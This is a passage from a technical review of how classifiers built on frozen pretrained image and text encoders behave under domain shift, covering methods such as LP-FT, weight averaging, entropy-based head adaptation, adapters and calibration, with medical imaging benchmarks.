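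How good the features are depends on the task as well as the encoder. *CoCoT-EEG* (2026), a paper on a model for electrical brain signals, found little difference between probing and full fine-tuning on tasks similar to the pretraining data, but the encoder needed extensive fine-tuning to recognise fine shades of emotion. On *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), a benchmark for identifying infrastructure in satellite images, linear probes scored low and fine-tuning raised the scores.

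Benchmarks may also overstate how well frozen encoders transfer, because pretraining may already have covered the target domain. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) questions whether current tests of CLIP are hard enough, pointing to evidence that CLIP's pretraining data already contained the supposedly unseen domains. The out-of-distribution scores on ImageNet variants in *DINOv3* (2025) do not show whether freezing beats fine-tuning, because they come from linear probes, which keep the encoder frozen.

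The 2022 finding that full fine-tuning can reduce accuracy in the target domain still holds when the encoder's features are good and the shift is large. It doesn't justify freezing encoders in general, because their features are often not good enough and developers can now fine-tune with less distortion.

### Limiting how far the features move

LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning) was the first remedy to come out of the theory, but its proof covers only the case of perfect features. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied a case in which the encoder lacks one feature that the task requires. The probe compensates by giving the existing features the wrong weights. When fine-tuning begins to learn the missing feature, those weights have to change, and the existing features change with them.

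In a small simulation with 20 pretrained features, one missing feature and 4,000 training examples, the linear probe could not get below a certain error, because no head can supply a missing feature. LP-FT did well at first but later distorted the old features about as much as full fine-tuning did. Training the encoder much more slowly than the head worked better. The network learned the new feature and left the old ones almost untouched, though training took longer. Penalizing changes to the encoder's pretrained weights also worked well.

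On real photographs the order may be different. Kumar and colleagues tried both remedies on Living-17, a higher learning rate for the head and an explicit penalty, and LP-FT beat them. This may be partly because they stopped training early, before much distortion could build up. But LP-FT has also failed on real images. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports results on SUN, a dataset of scenes. With DINOv2 and the full training set, LP-FT scored 74.2 and the linear probe alone scored 77.1. With 2% of the training images, LP-FT was slightly ahead.

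With CLIP, developers have another good starting point for the head. CLIP can classify images without further training (zero-shot classification) by comparing an image's embedding with the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". These phrase embeddings can serve as the initial head for fine-tuning.

The starting head seems to make a large difference. In the 2022 experiments, CLIP's ViT-B/16 averaged about 48% on the four shifted versions of ImageNet after full fine-tuning on ImageNet, and 58% with a linear probe. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, report 59.1% on the same four test sets after fully fine-tuning the same encoder with the text-based head. Other training settings may also differ between the two studies, but the figures suggest that a poor starting head caused much of the accuracy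 loss in 2022.

Even when it started from the text-based head, fine-tuning raised accuracy only on ImageNet itself, from 68.3% to 81.3%. It brought no gain on the shifted versions, where the zero-shot classifier averaged 59.5%. A method called WiSE-FT averages the corresponding weights of the original and fine-tuned encoders. The resulting classifier scored 81.7% on ImageNet and 64.4% on the shifted versions, beating both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned model.

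Morelli and colleagues also measured how far the features had moved. On a similarity scale where 1 means essentially the same arrangement of embeddings, the fully fine-tuned encoder scored 0.40 against the original, and the averaged encoder scored 0.83. Their own method, which lets fine-tuning strengthen or weaken concepts already present in CLIP's embeddings but discourages new ones, averaged 64.6% on the shifted versions. A simple penalty on any change to the embeddings reached 64.5%, so nearly all the benefit comes from limiting the movement.

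Weight averaging helps less when the pretrained model is weak. On iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs from camera traps, zero-shot CLIP had a macro-F1 of only 11.0 (out of 100) at new locations, and full fine-tuning raised it to 35.6. Equal averaging lowered it again to 30.8, and even the best mixture reached only 33.1. On satellite images from FMoW the best mixture did help, raising accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40.2% to 42.1%. (The zero-shot classifier is not a linear probe, so these results don't show how well a trained head on the frozen encoder would have done.)

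Weight averaging also works for object detection. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) examined detectors that had become worse at naming objects outside the fine-tuning vocabulary. Averaging only the weights recovered 6.28 points in one test and 2.74 in another. Averaging both the weights and the stored statistics in the normalisation layers recovered more, without lowering accuracy on the fine-tuning task.

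Developers can also improve the encoder before they freeze it. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) continued the self-supervised training of the SigLIP2 encoder on images from the new field, without task labels, and then tested it with the same kind of probe as before. On FMoW, worst-group accuracy rose from 30.0% to 35.1%, and to 36.8% when the training also used the images' metadata. RAD-DINO was trained in much the same way.

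All of these methods change the encoder's weights. A hospital that has only embeddings, or that shares one encoder among twenty heads, has to adapt the classifier without changing the encoder.

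## How can a classifier be adapted if the encoder cannot change?

A developer can retrain the head using unlabelled embeddings from the target domain, or put a trainable adapter between the encoder and the head. With access to the encoder's weights, the developer can also insert small trainable parts between its frozen layers. A frozen vision-language model can also be used to guide the training of a separate classifier. These methods can recover a good deal of accuracy when the embeddings still separate the classes in the target domain. They are less reliable when the classifier's initial predictions for the target images are poor, because most of these methods train mainly on those predictions.

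### What a frozen encoder fixes in advance

Much of the work on domain adaptation builds on an upper limit for target error that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a problem with two classes and any head h,

target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½d + λ

The divergence d measures how much the two domains differ for heads of a given type. Any two heads disagree on some share of the source images and some share of the target images, and ½d is the largest gap between those two shares across all pairs of heads. The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint classifier, the single head with the smallest sum of source and target error.

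For example, suppose each embedding is a single number, and the head classifies a patient as sick if the number is above a cut-off. At the first hospital, healthy patients have an embedding of 1 and sick patients have 3. At the second, a different scanner raises these values to 2.5 and 4.5. Half the patients at each hospital are sick.

A cut-off of 2 makes no errors at the first hospital but classifies everyone at the second as sick, so its target error is 50%. A cut-off of 2.75 makes no errors at either hospital, so λ is zero. The two cut-offs agree about every patient at the first hospital and disagree about half the patients at the second. No other pair of cut-offs gives a larger gap between the hospitals, so ½d is 0.5. The bound is therefore 0 + 0.5 + 0, or 50%, for both cut-offs, even though the cut-off of 2.75 makes no errors.

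With a frozen encoder and a linear head, d and λ are fixed before adaptation begins because they depend only on the embeddings and the type of head. Only the source error varies between heads, so the bound can't help a developer choose between heads that fit the source equally well. Getting from 2 to 2.75 therefore requires other information.

An adapter on the encoder's output can change all three terms. An adapter that turned every embedding below 2.75 into 1 and every other embedding into 3 would make the two hospitals look identical and reduce d to zero. An adapter that left 1 and 3 alone but turned 2.5 into 3 and 4.5 into 1 would also reduce d to zero. The source error would still be zero, but the classifier would get every patient at the second hospital wrong, because λ would rise from 0 to 1. Without target labels, a developer can measure the source error and the divergence but not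 λ, and so can't tell the good adapter from the bad one.

Neither a head nor an output adapter can separate two patients who have the same embedding, so the frozen encoder sets a minimum target error. Researchers can roughly estimate this minimum by training a probe with target labels, which a real adaptation method wouldn't have. *Decision Boundaries Matter* (Xie, Ding and colleagues, 2026) did this for a detector of fake images. Across 14 groups of unfamiliar forgeries, the head trained on the source averaged 80.0% accuracy, and a linear probe trained on target labels averaged 93.8% with the same encoder. About two-thirds of the errors therefore came from the head. However, the researchers had tuned the encoder, a CLIP model, with LoRA on labelled forgeries before freezing it, so its features already suited the task.

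### Moving the decision boundary

If the embeddings are good enough, the classifier only needs a better boundary, which must be found without target labels. *Feature-Space Planes Searcher* (FPS; Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains only a linear head, using labelled source embeddings and unlabelled target embeddings. The method assumes that images of the same class form clusters in both domains, so a good boundary should run through the gaps between clusters.

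FPS looks for the gaps using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the head predicts class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on for an image, the entropy is −Σ pₖ log pₖ. A prediction of (0.5, 0.5) has an entropy of 0.69, and a prediction of (0.99, 0.01) has 0.06. Images close to the boundary get uncertain predictions, so reducing the average entropy pushes the boundary away from crowded regions. The head could also reduce the entropy by confidently putting every image in one class. To prevent this, FPS also raises the entropy of the average prediction over all target images, which favours using all the classes equally.

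Training starts with most of the weight on the source labels and gradually shifts it to the target terms. FPS also penalises heads whose predictions change when it averages an image's patch features with different random weights. Two further weightings reduce the influence of images in dense clusters, which would otherwise outweigh rare classes, and of images very close to the boundary. The random averaging requires the stored features of every patch, so the full version of FPS needs more than the single embedding that an interface might return.

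In VisDA-2017, the source images are computer renderings of objects and the target images are photographs. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100 on this dataset for a frozen ResNet-101 and shows how much performance depends on combining the two entropy terms.

| Training | Macro-F1 on photographs |
|---|---|
| Source labels only | 65.5 |
| Source labels, lower entropy per image | 62.0 |
| Source labels, higher entropy of the average | 68.2 |
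| Source labels, both entropy terms | 82.8 |
| All of the above, with random averaging and boundary weighting | 84.7 |

The gain was smaller where the encoder already transferred well. On one task from Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects, the full method raised accuracy from 86.2% to 91.8% with a ViT-B/16 encoder.

FPS is competitive with methods that retrain the encoder, but doesn't always match them. With ViT-B/16, it averaged 86.4% on Office-Home, against 86.2% for MIC, a strong method that trains the encoder to make consistent predictions for masked images. On VisDA-2017, FPS reached 89.5% and MIC reached 92.8%. On one Office-Home task, Cheng and colleagues also varied how much of a ResNet-50 they trained. Target accuracy was 80.0% when they trained only the head, 79.3% when they also trained the last block, and 77.4% when they trained the whole network. These differences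 are small, but they agree with the theory of feature distortion.

The clustering assumption matters more than the distance between the domains. Cheng and colleagues altered the target embeddings, either moving whole classes away from their source positions or spreading out the images within each class. FPS handled moved classes fairly well, but its accuracy fell sharply when the classes spread out and overlapped. Their method for choosing training settings also became less reliable as the classes spread, because it has no target labels to use and instead picks the settings that give the most compact predicted classes.

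Another problem for medical use is that raising the entropy of the average prediction favours equal class sizes. Pneumonia was rare in the NIH chest X-rays, so this term would push the head towards classifying half the patients as having pneumonia. FPS still improved macro-F1 on unbalanced versions of VisDA-2017, but those have 12 classes of objects, so the result may not carry over to detecting one rare disease.

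GraRA, the method that Xie and colleagues propose for fake images, doesn't need the source data at all. It starts from the source head and a set of unlabelled target embeddings, and adapts the head in four steps:

1. Take the 10% of target images with the lowest scores as "real" anchors and the 10% with the highest scores as "fake" anchors. Move the cut-off to the midpoint between the two groups' median scores.
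2. Find 32 directions in which the embeddings vary most, giving more weight to images near the cut-off. Remove from each direction any part that points the same way as the source head's weights.
3. Link each image to its 240 nearest neighbours and repeatedly average its score with theirs. Anchors mostly keep their starting scores, and uncertain images mostly take on those of their neighbours.
4. Adjust the head along the 32 directions so that its predictions match the averaged scores and similar images get similar predictions.

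The new head is w + Uc, where w is the source head's weights, U holds the 32 fixed directions, and c is a list of 32 numbers. In the last step, training changes only c. The new head takes no more compute to run than the old one.

| Adaptation | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 0.878 |
| New cut-off only | 82.2% | 0.878 |
| GraRA's training signals, all 769 head weights trained | 80.1% | 0.881 |
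| GraRA | 84.4% | 0.913 |

Moving the cut-off provided half of GraRA's gain in accuracy and left the AUROC unchanged. Training all 769 weights on the same signals was barely better than no adaptation. The signals contain errors, and a head with more trainable weights can evidently fit more of them. SHOT, which retrains the encoder, reached 81.8% from the same starting point. GraRA also improved a different detector, EFFORT, by 2.6 to 3.6 points in each of four forgery categories.

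Even so, GraRA closed only about a third of the gap to the probe trained on target labels. It did badly on documents forged with AI, where the source head's AUROC was 0.541, little better than guessing. Only 51.4% of the "fake" anchors in that group were fake, so GraRA was averaging unreliable scores across neighbours. It reached 58.5% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for the probe. The embeddings contained most of the information needed for classification, but GraRA could not extract it without labels.

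The anchors would also be unreliable for a rare disease. If 1.2% of patients have pneumonia, as in the NIH data, and the top 10% of scores become "sick" anchors, at most 12% of those anchors can be right. Xie and colleagues found stable results when fakes made up from 10% to 90% of the target images, but they didn't test lower shares.

### Training an adapter to align the domains

Older domain adaptation methods usually train the encoder to give source and target images similar features. When the encoder is frozen, an adapter on its output can do this instead. The classifier is then v·a(g(x)), where a is the adapter. *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* compares three losses for training such an adapter.

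DANN, short for domain-adversarial neural network, adds a second small classifier that tries to tell from a(g(x)) which domain an example came from. This domain classifier learns to reduce its own error, while the adapter and head learn to reduce

classification loss − 0.1 × domain loss

The minus sign rewards the adapter for making the domains hard to tell apart. In practice, the training signal from the domain classifier changes sign on its way into the adapter, a trick called gradient reversal. If even a good domain classifier can only guess, the divergence d is probably small. (With patients' sex in place of the domain, the same procedure can remove demographic information from features.)

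MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, compares the two sets of features directly. It first defines the similarity of two feature lists as k(u, w) = exp(−‖u − w‖²/2), which is 1 for identical lists and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With s and s′ standing for source examples and t and t′ for target examples, the loss is

average k(s, s′) + average k(t, t′) − 2 × average k(s, t)

For one source example at 0 and one target example at 1, this gives 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.61, or about 0.79, and it gives zero if the two examples are identical. MMD needs no second classifier, but like DANN it ignores the target's classes, so it can match positive reviews in one domain with negative reviews in the other.

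Supervised contrastive loss doesn't compare the domains. It uses source labels to bring examples of the same class together and push different classes apart. For an example i and another example p from the same class, the loss is

−log [exp(zᵢ·zₚ/0.07) / Σ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/0.07)]

where z is the adapter's output scaled to length 1 and the sum covers every other example j in the batch. Suppose a positive review has a similarity of 0.8 to another positive review and 0.7 to the only negative one. The fraction is then 0.81 and the loss 0.21. If both similarities were 0.8, the loss would be 0.69.

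The study trained its adapters on about 72,000 Amazon and Yelp reviews of products and restaurants, labelled positive or negative. The target domains were film reviews and financial news sentences. The study tested three general text encoders from the Qwen3-Embedding family, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion weights, and FinBERT, a much smaller encoder further pretrained on financial text. In the last two of five passes through the data, training could also include target texts whose predicted label had a confidence of at least 0.95.

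Adaptation barely improved scores on film reviews. With source labels alone, the four encoders had macro-F1 scores between 0.856 and 0.928, and no combination of losses raised any of them by more than 0.003. Film reviews resemble product reviews closely enough that the source head already worked. The paper states that each encoder's results fell within 0.006 of each other, but in its table this is true only of the 0.6B and 8B models. The spread was 0.020 for the 4B model and 0.028 for FinBERT because the extra losses lowered their scores.

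On financial news the differences were much larger, as the macro-F1 scores show.

| Training losses | Qwen 0.6B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.421 | 0.902 |
| With DANN | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.428 | 0.796 |
| With MMD | 0.442 | 0.728 | 0.331 | 0.923 |
| With contrastive loss | 0.549 | 0.613 | 0.399 | 0.978 |
| With DANN and MMD | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.412 | 0.891 |
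| With all three | 0.537 | 0.689 | 0.428 | 0.763 |

DANN and MMD together raised the smallest Qwen model from 0.309 to 0.637, but DANN alone lowered FinBERT from 0.902 to 0.796. According to the paper, alignment helps a general encoder because it lacks knowledge of the target domain, whereas FinBERT already has that knowledge and DANN makes the adapter discard it. This is plausible because the features that mark a text as financial may also show whether the news is good, and removing them would reduce d but raise λ.

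But the financial test had only 93 examples, so FinBERT's drop of 0.106 amounts to roughly ten sentences, and its gain from the contrastive loss amounts to about seven. Every score except the 8B model's also comes from a single training run. The 8B model's scores, averaged over three runs, had standard deviations of up to 0.118, larger than either change. The adapters had also trained on the test sentences, without their labels, so the scores don't measure how well the classifiers would do on new financial news.

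The gain for the 0.6B model is too large to be explained by the choice of test sentences, but alignment may not be the main reason for it. The contrastive loss, which doesn't align the domains, produced almost three-quarters of the gain by itself. The starting score of 0.309 is also suspiciously low, since labelling all 93 sentences positive would have scored about 0.38 and labelling them all negative about 0.28. The unadapted classifier probably labelled nearly every sentence negative. If so, a new cut-off might have fixed much of the problem, but the study didn't test this.

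The order of training seems to have mattered more than any of the losses. In a separate experiment, the 8B model scored 0.944 when trained with all three losses on film reviews and then financial news, but 0.428 when trained with the same losses on financial news alone. As a preliminary guideline, the paper suggests aligning the domains when the target domain is unfamiliar to the encoder and using contrastive loss when it is familiar. The results are too few and too noisy to support a firmer recommendation.

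### Tokens between the frozen layers

A developer with the encoder's weights can correct the features before they reach the end of the encoder. Rein, published in 2024, does this for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, and Rein++ extends it to unlabelled target images. If f is the output of one frozen layer, the next layer receives

f + Δ(f)

where Δ(f) is a correction computed from a set of trainable tokens. Each token is a list of numbers as long as the features of one patch, and each layer has 100 of them. For every patch, Rein calculates how similar its features are to each token and turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1. It then adds up transformed versions of the tokens in those proportions, and a small network converts the result into the correction. Patches showing a road and patches showing a cyclist can therefore receive different corrections.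 Rein leaves one token out of the sum, so that a patch whose features need no change can give most of its share to that token.

To reduce the number of trainable weights, all layers share the small networks, and each layer's tokens are the product of two thin matrices, as in LoRA. For DINOv2-Large, this adds 2.99 million trainable weights to 304 million frozen ones. The segmentation head is trainable too.

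Wei and colleagues trained on street scenes from a video game, without any target images, and tested on three collections of real street photographs. They measured mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, intersection over union is the number of pixels that both the classifier and the human annotators assigned to the class, divided by the number that either assigned to it. mIoU is the average over the classes. The table gives the mean mIoU across the three collections, out of 100.

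| Encoder | Full fine-tuning | Frozen encoder, trained head | Frozen layers with tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Large | 53.0 | 52.9 | 59.2 |
| DINOv2-Large | 61.7 | 65.6 | 67.5 |
| EVA02-Large | 62.5 | 58.9 | 64.5 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 62.0 | 65.1 | 68.4 |
| Radio-Giant | 66.4 | 61.0 | 68.8 |
| InternVL-C (6B) | too large to train | 61.1 | 66.8 |

Plain freezing beat full fine-tuning only for the two DINOv2 encoders and did clearly worse for EVA02 and Radio. The tokens did best with every encoder, though not always when the source consisted of real street photographs. With EVA02 and that source, full fine-tuning averaged 69.0 and the tokens 67.5.

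Adding trainable weights inside the encoder was not enough by itself to improve the average score. With DINOv2-Large, the frozen encoder averaged 65.6, LoRA 65.3, and three other common methods between 64.4 and 65.7. Wei and colleagues designed Rein for this task, while the other methods are general-purpose, so the comparison may not carry over to classifying whole images.

Rein++ then adapts the tokens and the head to unlabelled target images, using a student and a teacher model, as RAD-DINO's pretraining did. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, and its predictions serve as labels for the target images. The student is trained on labelled source images, images that combine pieces of source and target scenes, and target images with parts hidden. The Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects without naming them, helps correct the edges.

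Adaptation to Cityscapes, one of the real collections, raised the mIoU from 71.9 to 78.2 with Radio-Giant and from 62.4 to 72.0 with CLIP-Large. The best earlier method that Wei and colleagues list reached 76.8 after the same kind of training. Earlier methods mostly used much smaller encoders, so Radio-Giant's modest lead may come partly from the encoder. The gain within each encoder is better evidence that unlabelled target images help even when the original layers stay frozen.

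Because the tokens change the embedding itself, they can reduce error below the minimum that an output adapter could reach. For example, they might preserve a detail that the later layers would otherwise discard. But, as with other adapters inside the encoder, a developer can't compute the embeddings once and store them.

### A second model as a guide

The failure on forged documents came from relying on a source classifier that had almost no information about the target. A vision-language model such as CLIP can provide a second set of predictions through zero-shot classification. The vision-language model stays frozen while its predictions guide the training of the classifier, which is usually updated.

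*Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Frozen Multimodal Foundation Model* (Tang, Su and colleagues, 2024) introduces DIFO, a method that needs no source images. The target model starts as a copy of the source classifier, and DIFO then alternates between two steps. The first step adjusts CLIP's text prompt, a short list of trainable numbers that replaces words such as "a photo of a", so that CLIP's predictions share more information with those of the target model. The second step trains the target model to follow the adjusted CLIP's predictions.

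Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Learning with Multiple Foundation Models for Source-Free Domain Adaptation*, argue that a model adapted with guidance from a single foundation model inherits the foundation model's weaknesses. CLIP, for example, is good at recognising the overall category of an image but often misses local detail. Their method, CoMA, adds BLIP, a captioning model that is more sensitive to detail. BLIP has no classification head, so CoMA first trains a copy of the source classifier on labels derived from BLIP's output and uses this copy in BLIP's place.

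CoMA then adjusts CLIP's prompt and the BLIP copy so that both guides agree better with the target model, with a penalty that keeps them from becoming redundant. When both guides predict the same class for an image, CoMA uses that class as the training label. When they disagree, CoMA trains the target model to make confident predictions that vary across images, much as FPS does with its two entropy terms.

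To measure agreement, CoMA uses mutual information, which is high when one model's predictions reveal a lot about the other's. Estimates of it are unreliable in small batches. With 126 classes and a batch of 64 images, at least 62 classes have no example, and ordinary training would still strengthen the link between the two models' predictions for them. CoMA therefore splits the classes into those that at least one model predicts for some image in the batch and those that neither does, and maximises

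I(predicted classes) − (log m / log n) × I(other classes)

where I is mutual information, and m and n are the numbers of classes in the two groups. If 20 of the 126 classes are predicted, the second term has a weight of 0.64.

Lee and colleagues report that CoMA outperformed earlier source-free methods on four benchmarks, including Office-Home and VisDA. These benchmarks mostly show everyday objects, which CLIP and BLIP already recognize well from pretraining. Their guidance is less useful for images they recognize poorly. On the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, for instance, zero-shot CLIP did so poorly that much of its guidance would be wrong. Requiring the two models' predictions to match removes some of the errors, but probably not those that both models learned from similar web collections of images and captions.

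## Where do frozen features fail in a new domain?

Frozen features often fail when the target images come from different equipment or contain a different mix of classes. A classifier trained on these features can be almost perfect on new images from the source domain and still misclassify half the target images with high confidence. Simple corrections recover part of the lost accuracy, but some reduce it further when one class is much more common than the others. Published scores may also be too high, because the pretraining data often included images from the supposedly new domain.

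### White blood cells from four sources

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested 15 frozen encoders on photographs of single white blood cells. The task was to classify each cell as a neutrophil, lymphocyte, monocyte, eosinophil or basophil. They trained linear probes on 70% of the 10,298 images in the Acevedo dataset and tested them on the rest and on three datasets from other laboratories. The table shows macro-F1 for some of the encoders.

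| Encoder | Pretraining images | Acevedo (source) | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DinoBloom-L | blood cells | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| DinoBloom-S (smaller) | blood cells | 0.995 | 0.613 | 0.671 | 0.341 |
| RedDino | blood cells, mainly red | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DINOv2-B | general | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
| Phikon | tissue slides | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 |
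| CLIP-B/16 | general, with text | 0.981 | 0.387 | 0.386 | 0.337 |
| Mean of all 15 | | 0.990 | 0.518 | 0.555 | 0.347 |

Sharma and Tapadiva report a fall of 34% to 72%. The range for individual scores was slightly wider, from 29% for RedDino on MLL23 to 75% for a small DINOv2 on Raabin.

DinoBloom-L scored highest on the source data and on Matek, but came fifth on Raabin and tenth on MLL23. The paper describes MLL23 as the most shifted target, although average scores were lower on Raabin. The images were 224 pixels wide, whereas DinoBloom's default is 518. At 518 pixels, DinoBloom-L gained about 0.07 on a subset of MLL23, but DinoBloom-S and RedDino still scored higher.

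Source scores predict target scores poorly here because they are nearly the same across encoders. With each dataset used in turn as the source, the median rank correlation between source and target scores was 0.45, and in 8 of 12 transfers the best encoder on the source was not the best on the target. In the chest X-ray transfer from adults to children, source scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.92, which made them more useful for telling good encoders from bad ones.

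Freezing may not have caused the drop. A small network trained from scratch on Acevedo scored 0.584 on Matek, better than most of the frozen encoders, but only 0.255 on MLL23 and 0.096 on Raabin. Sharma and Tapadiva didn't fine-tune the 15 encoders on Acevedo, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning would have made the drop smaller or larger.

On MLL23, the probe on DinoBloom-B labelled 57% of lymphocytes as neutrophils and recognised only 16% correctly, while the probe on DINOv2-B recognised 82%. Artificially changing the stain colours did not reproduce the failure. The largest measurable change was in the average value of each feature, as if the features of every image from a new scanner had shifted by roughly the same amount.

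Every encoder tested for it also encoded the source of the image. A linear classifier identified which of the four datasets a cell came from with 99.7% accuracy on average, and 99.0% when all the cells were of one type. Accuracy was too high across all the encoders to predict which ones would transfer badly. But removing the three feature directions that best separated the datasets, then retraining the head, raised average macro-F1 on the targets by 0.063 without lowering it on the source. The original heads had evidently relied on those directions to some extent.

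### Confident mistakes

A laboratory might ask a technician to check only the cells that the software is unsure about. This works only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a classifier is from this. It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

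where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, and the other two terms are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose a classifier labels 60 cells with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and labels 40 cells with 60% confidence and gets 24 right. The first bin has an accuracy of 75%, a gap of 0.15, and the second has no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09.

On Acevedo, the blood-cell probes had an average ECE of 0.004. On the three targets it was 0.35, mostly from overconfidence.

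The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides the head's scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. In a two-class problem, T = 3 reduces a score of 3, or 95% confidence, to a score of 1, or 73%. Every score shrinks by the same factor, so the predicted classes stay the same. Developers choose the T that gives the best probabilities on labelled images they have set aside.

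Fitting the temperature T on source images helps little. The probes were already well calibrated on Acevedo, so the best T was close to 1, and applying it to the targets lowered the ECE only from 0.348 to 0.315. Choosing T with all the target labels lowered it to 0.070. A few labels gave most of this improvement. In a separate run, ECE fell from 0.351 to 0.165 with four labelled target cells and to 0.088 with 32. Labelling 32 cells per scanner is a small job, but using them to adjust T improves only the confidence estimates and doesn't correct any wrong predictions.

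Corrections based on source data work better when the classifier itself transfers well. In Koyun's pathology benchmark, a temperature chosen on the source increased calibration error on the target in 16% of cases when tumour probes moved between hospitals, and in 61% of cases when the classes changed meaning and accuracy fell to chance. More source labels also tended to worsen target calibration when a probe's AUROC on the target was below about 0.85, and to improve it when the AUROC was higher. This threshold is specific to those experiments, and among the hospital transfers only CLIP fell below it.

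A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not make a classifier useful. If 90% of patients are healthy, a classifier that calls everyone healthy with 90% confidence has an ECE of zero. Koyun found that the CLIP probe put 92% of breast-tissue images in one class, yet after temperature scaling it was the best calibrated of the eight encoders on that dataset.

### Re-centring the features

If a scanner shifts all the features by about the same amount, subtracting the shift should help. Heads are often trained on features standardised by subtracting each feature's average over the source images and dividing by its standard deviation. The obvious adjustment at a new laboratory is to use the averages and standard deviations of the new images instead, which requires no labels.

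Subtracting the batch mean from each feature fails under label shift because the mean depends on the mix of classes as well as the scanner. Suppose one feature averages +1 for common cells and −1 for rare cells, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class, and the head's cut-off is 0. A new scanner adds 0.5, which moves the class averages to 1.5 and −0.5. If 90% of the new cells are common, the batch mean is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 1.3, and subtracting it moves the class averages to 0.2 and −1.8. About 34% of the common cells are then on the wrong side of the cut-off. Without the correction, the head would have misclassified 16% of the rare cells and almost none of the common ones.

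Class-balanced re-standardisation (CBR) instead averages the class means, giving each class equal weight. In the example, the average is (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5, which is the shift the scanner added, so subtracting it returns the class means to +1 and −1. About 2% of each class is then on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

The new cells have no labels, so CBR assigns them to classes using the source head's predictions. Wrong predictions can remove much of the benefit. If the head put a third of the common cells in the rare class, and every common cell had a value of 1.5, the predicted rare class would have a mean of 1.0. CBR would then subtract 1.25, which is hardly better than subtracting the batch mean. If the head put every cell in one class, CBR would subtract the batch mean.

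Sharma and Tapadiva tested the correction on each of their three target datasets with six class mixes, making 18 scenarios. One mix resembled normal blood, with 62% neutrophils and 1% basophils, and another had 80% neutrophils. The table shows the change in macro-F1 compared with no adaptation, averaged over the 15 encoders.

| Method | Mean change | Worst scenario | Scenarios made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
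| Batch mean and standard deviation | +0.032 | −0.112 | 6 of 18 |
| Training for confident, varied predictions | −0.029 | −0.265 | 10 of 18 |
| Correcting only the class proportions | −0.035 | −0.051 | 18 of 18 |
| CBR | +0.059 | +0.007 | 0 of 18 |
| CBR with the true labels | +0.098 | +0.023 | 0 of 18 |

Using the batch statistics helped when the classes were fairly balanced, but lowered macro-F1 by about 0.07 on the normal-blood mix and 0.08 on the mix with 80% neutrophils. The training method in the second row uses the SHOT objective. Like the FPS objective, it favours equal class sizes, so it is poorly suited to unbalanced targets. The method in the third row estimates the new class proportions and adjusts the predictions to match, but does not correct the shifted features.

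CBR achieved about 60% of the gain that true labels would have allowed. Although it produced an average gain in each scenario, it made results worse in 29 of the 270 combinations of encoder and scenario, by up to 0.09. Most of these 29 involved the two most unbalanced mixes, and about half involved a DinoBloom encoder. Batch size also matters. With 16 cells of the normal-blood mix, CBR made 46% of batches worse. Sharma and Tapadiva recommend at least 32 cells, but even with 128, CBR made a third of the normal-blood batches worse, and the average gain was only 0.020.

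CBR also lowered the average ECE on the targets from 0.348 to 0.290, or to 0.254 with source-based temperature scaling. A laboratory would still need some target labels to get trustworthy confidence values.

Unbalanced classes also make it harder to choose an encoder without target labels. One method is to pick the encoder whose predictions are spread most evenly over the classes. This method found the best encoder when the MLL23 classes were balanced, but with three unbalanced mixes it led to encoders that scored 0.25 to 0.37 below the best.

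### Mammograms from ten datasets

In *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography*, Germani, Selin-Türk and colleagues (2025) combined ten datasets from countries including the United States, China, Egypt and Lebanon. They trained linear probes on five frozen encoders to predict diagnosis (healthy, benign or malignant) and breast density (four classes, from A, the least dense, to D). Seven datasets had labels for diagnosis and eight had labels for density.

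MammoCLIP, pretrained on 25,355 mammograms, was the best encoder overall. The table shows its F1 scores, averaged over the classes in proportion to their size. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across datasets.

| Training of the head | Diagnosis | Density |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset, tested on the same dataset | 0.73 ± 0.11 | 0.53 ± 0.19 |
| One dataset, tested on the others | 0.32 ± 0.11 | 0.42 ± 0.08 |
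| All datasets pooled | 0.65 ± 0.14 | 0.59 ± 0.17 |
| Pooled, with DANN | 0.54 ± 0.14 | 0.56 ± 0.16 |
| Pooled, with FairDisCO | 0.63 ± 0.14 | 0.54 ± 0.17 |
| Pooled, with FADES | 0.62 ± 0.16 | 0.57 ± 0.16 |
| Pooled, with a mixture of experts | 0.64 ± 0.13 | 0.55 ± 0.17 |
| Pooled, with GroupDRO | 0.57 ± 0.14 | 0.66 ± 0.08 |

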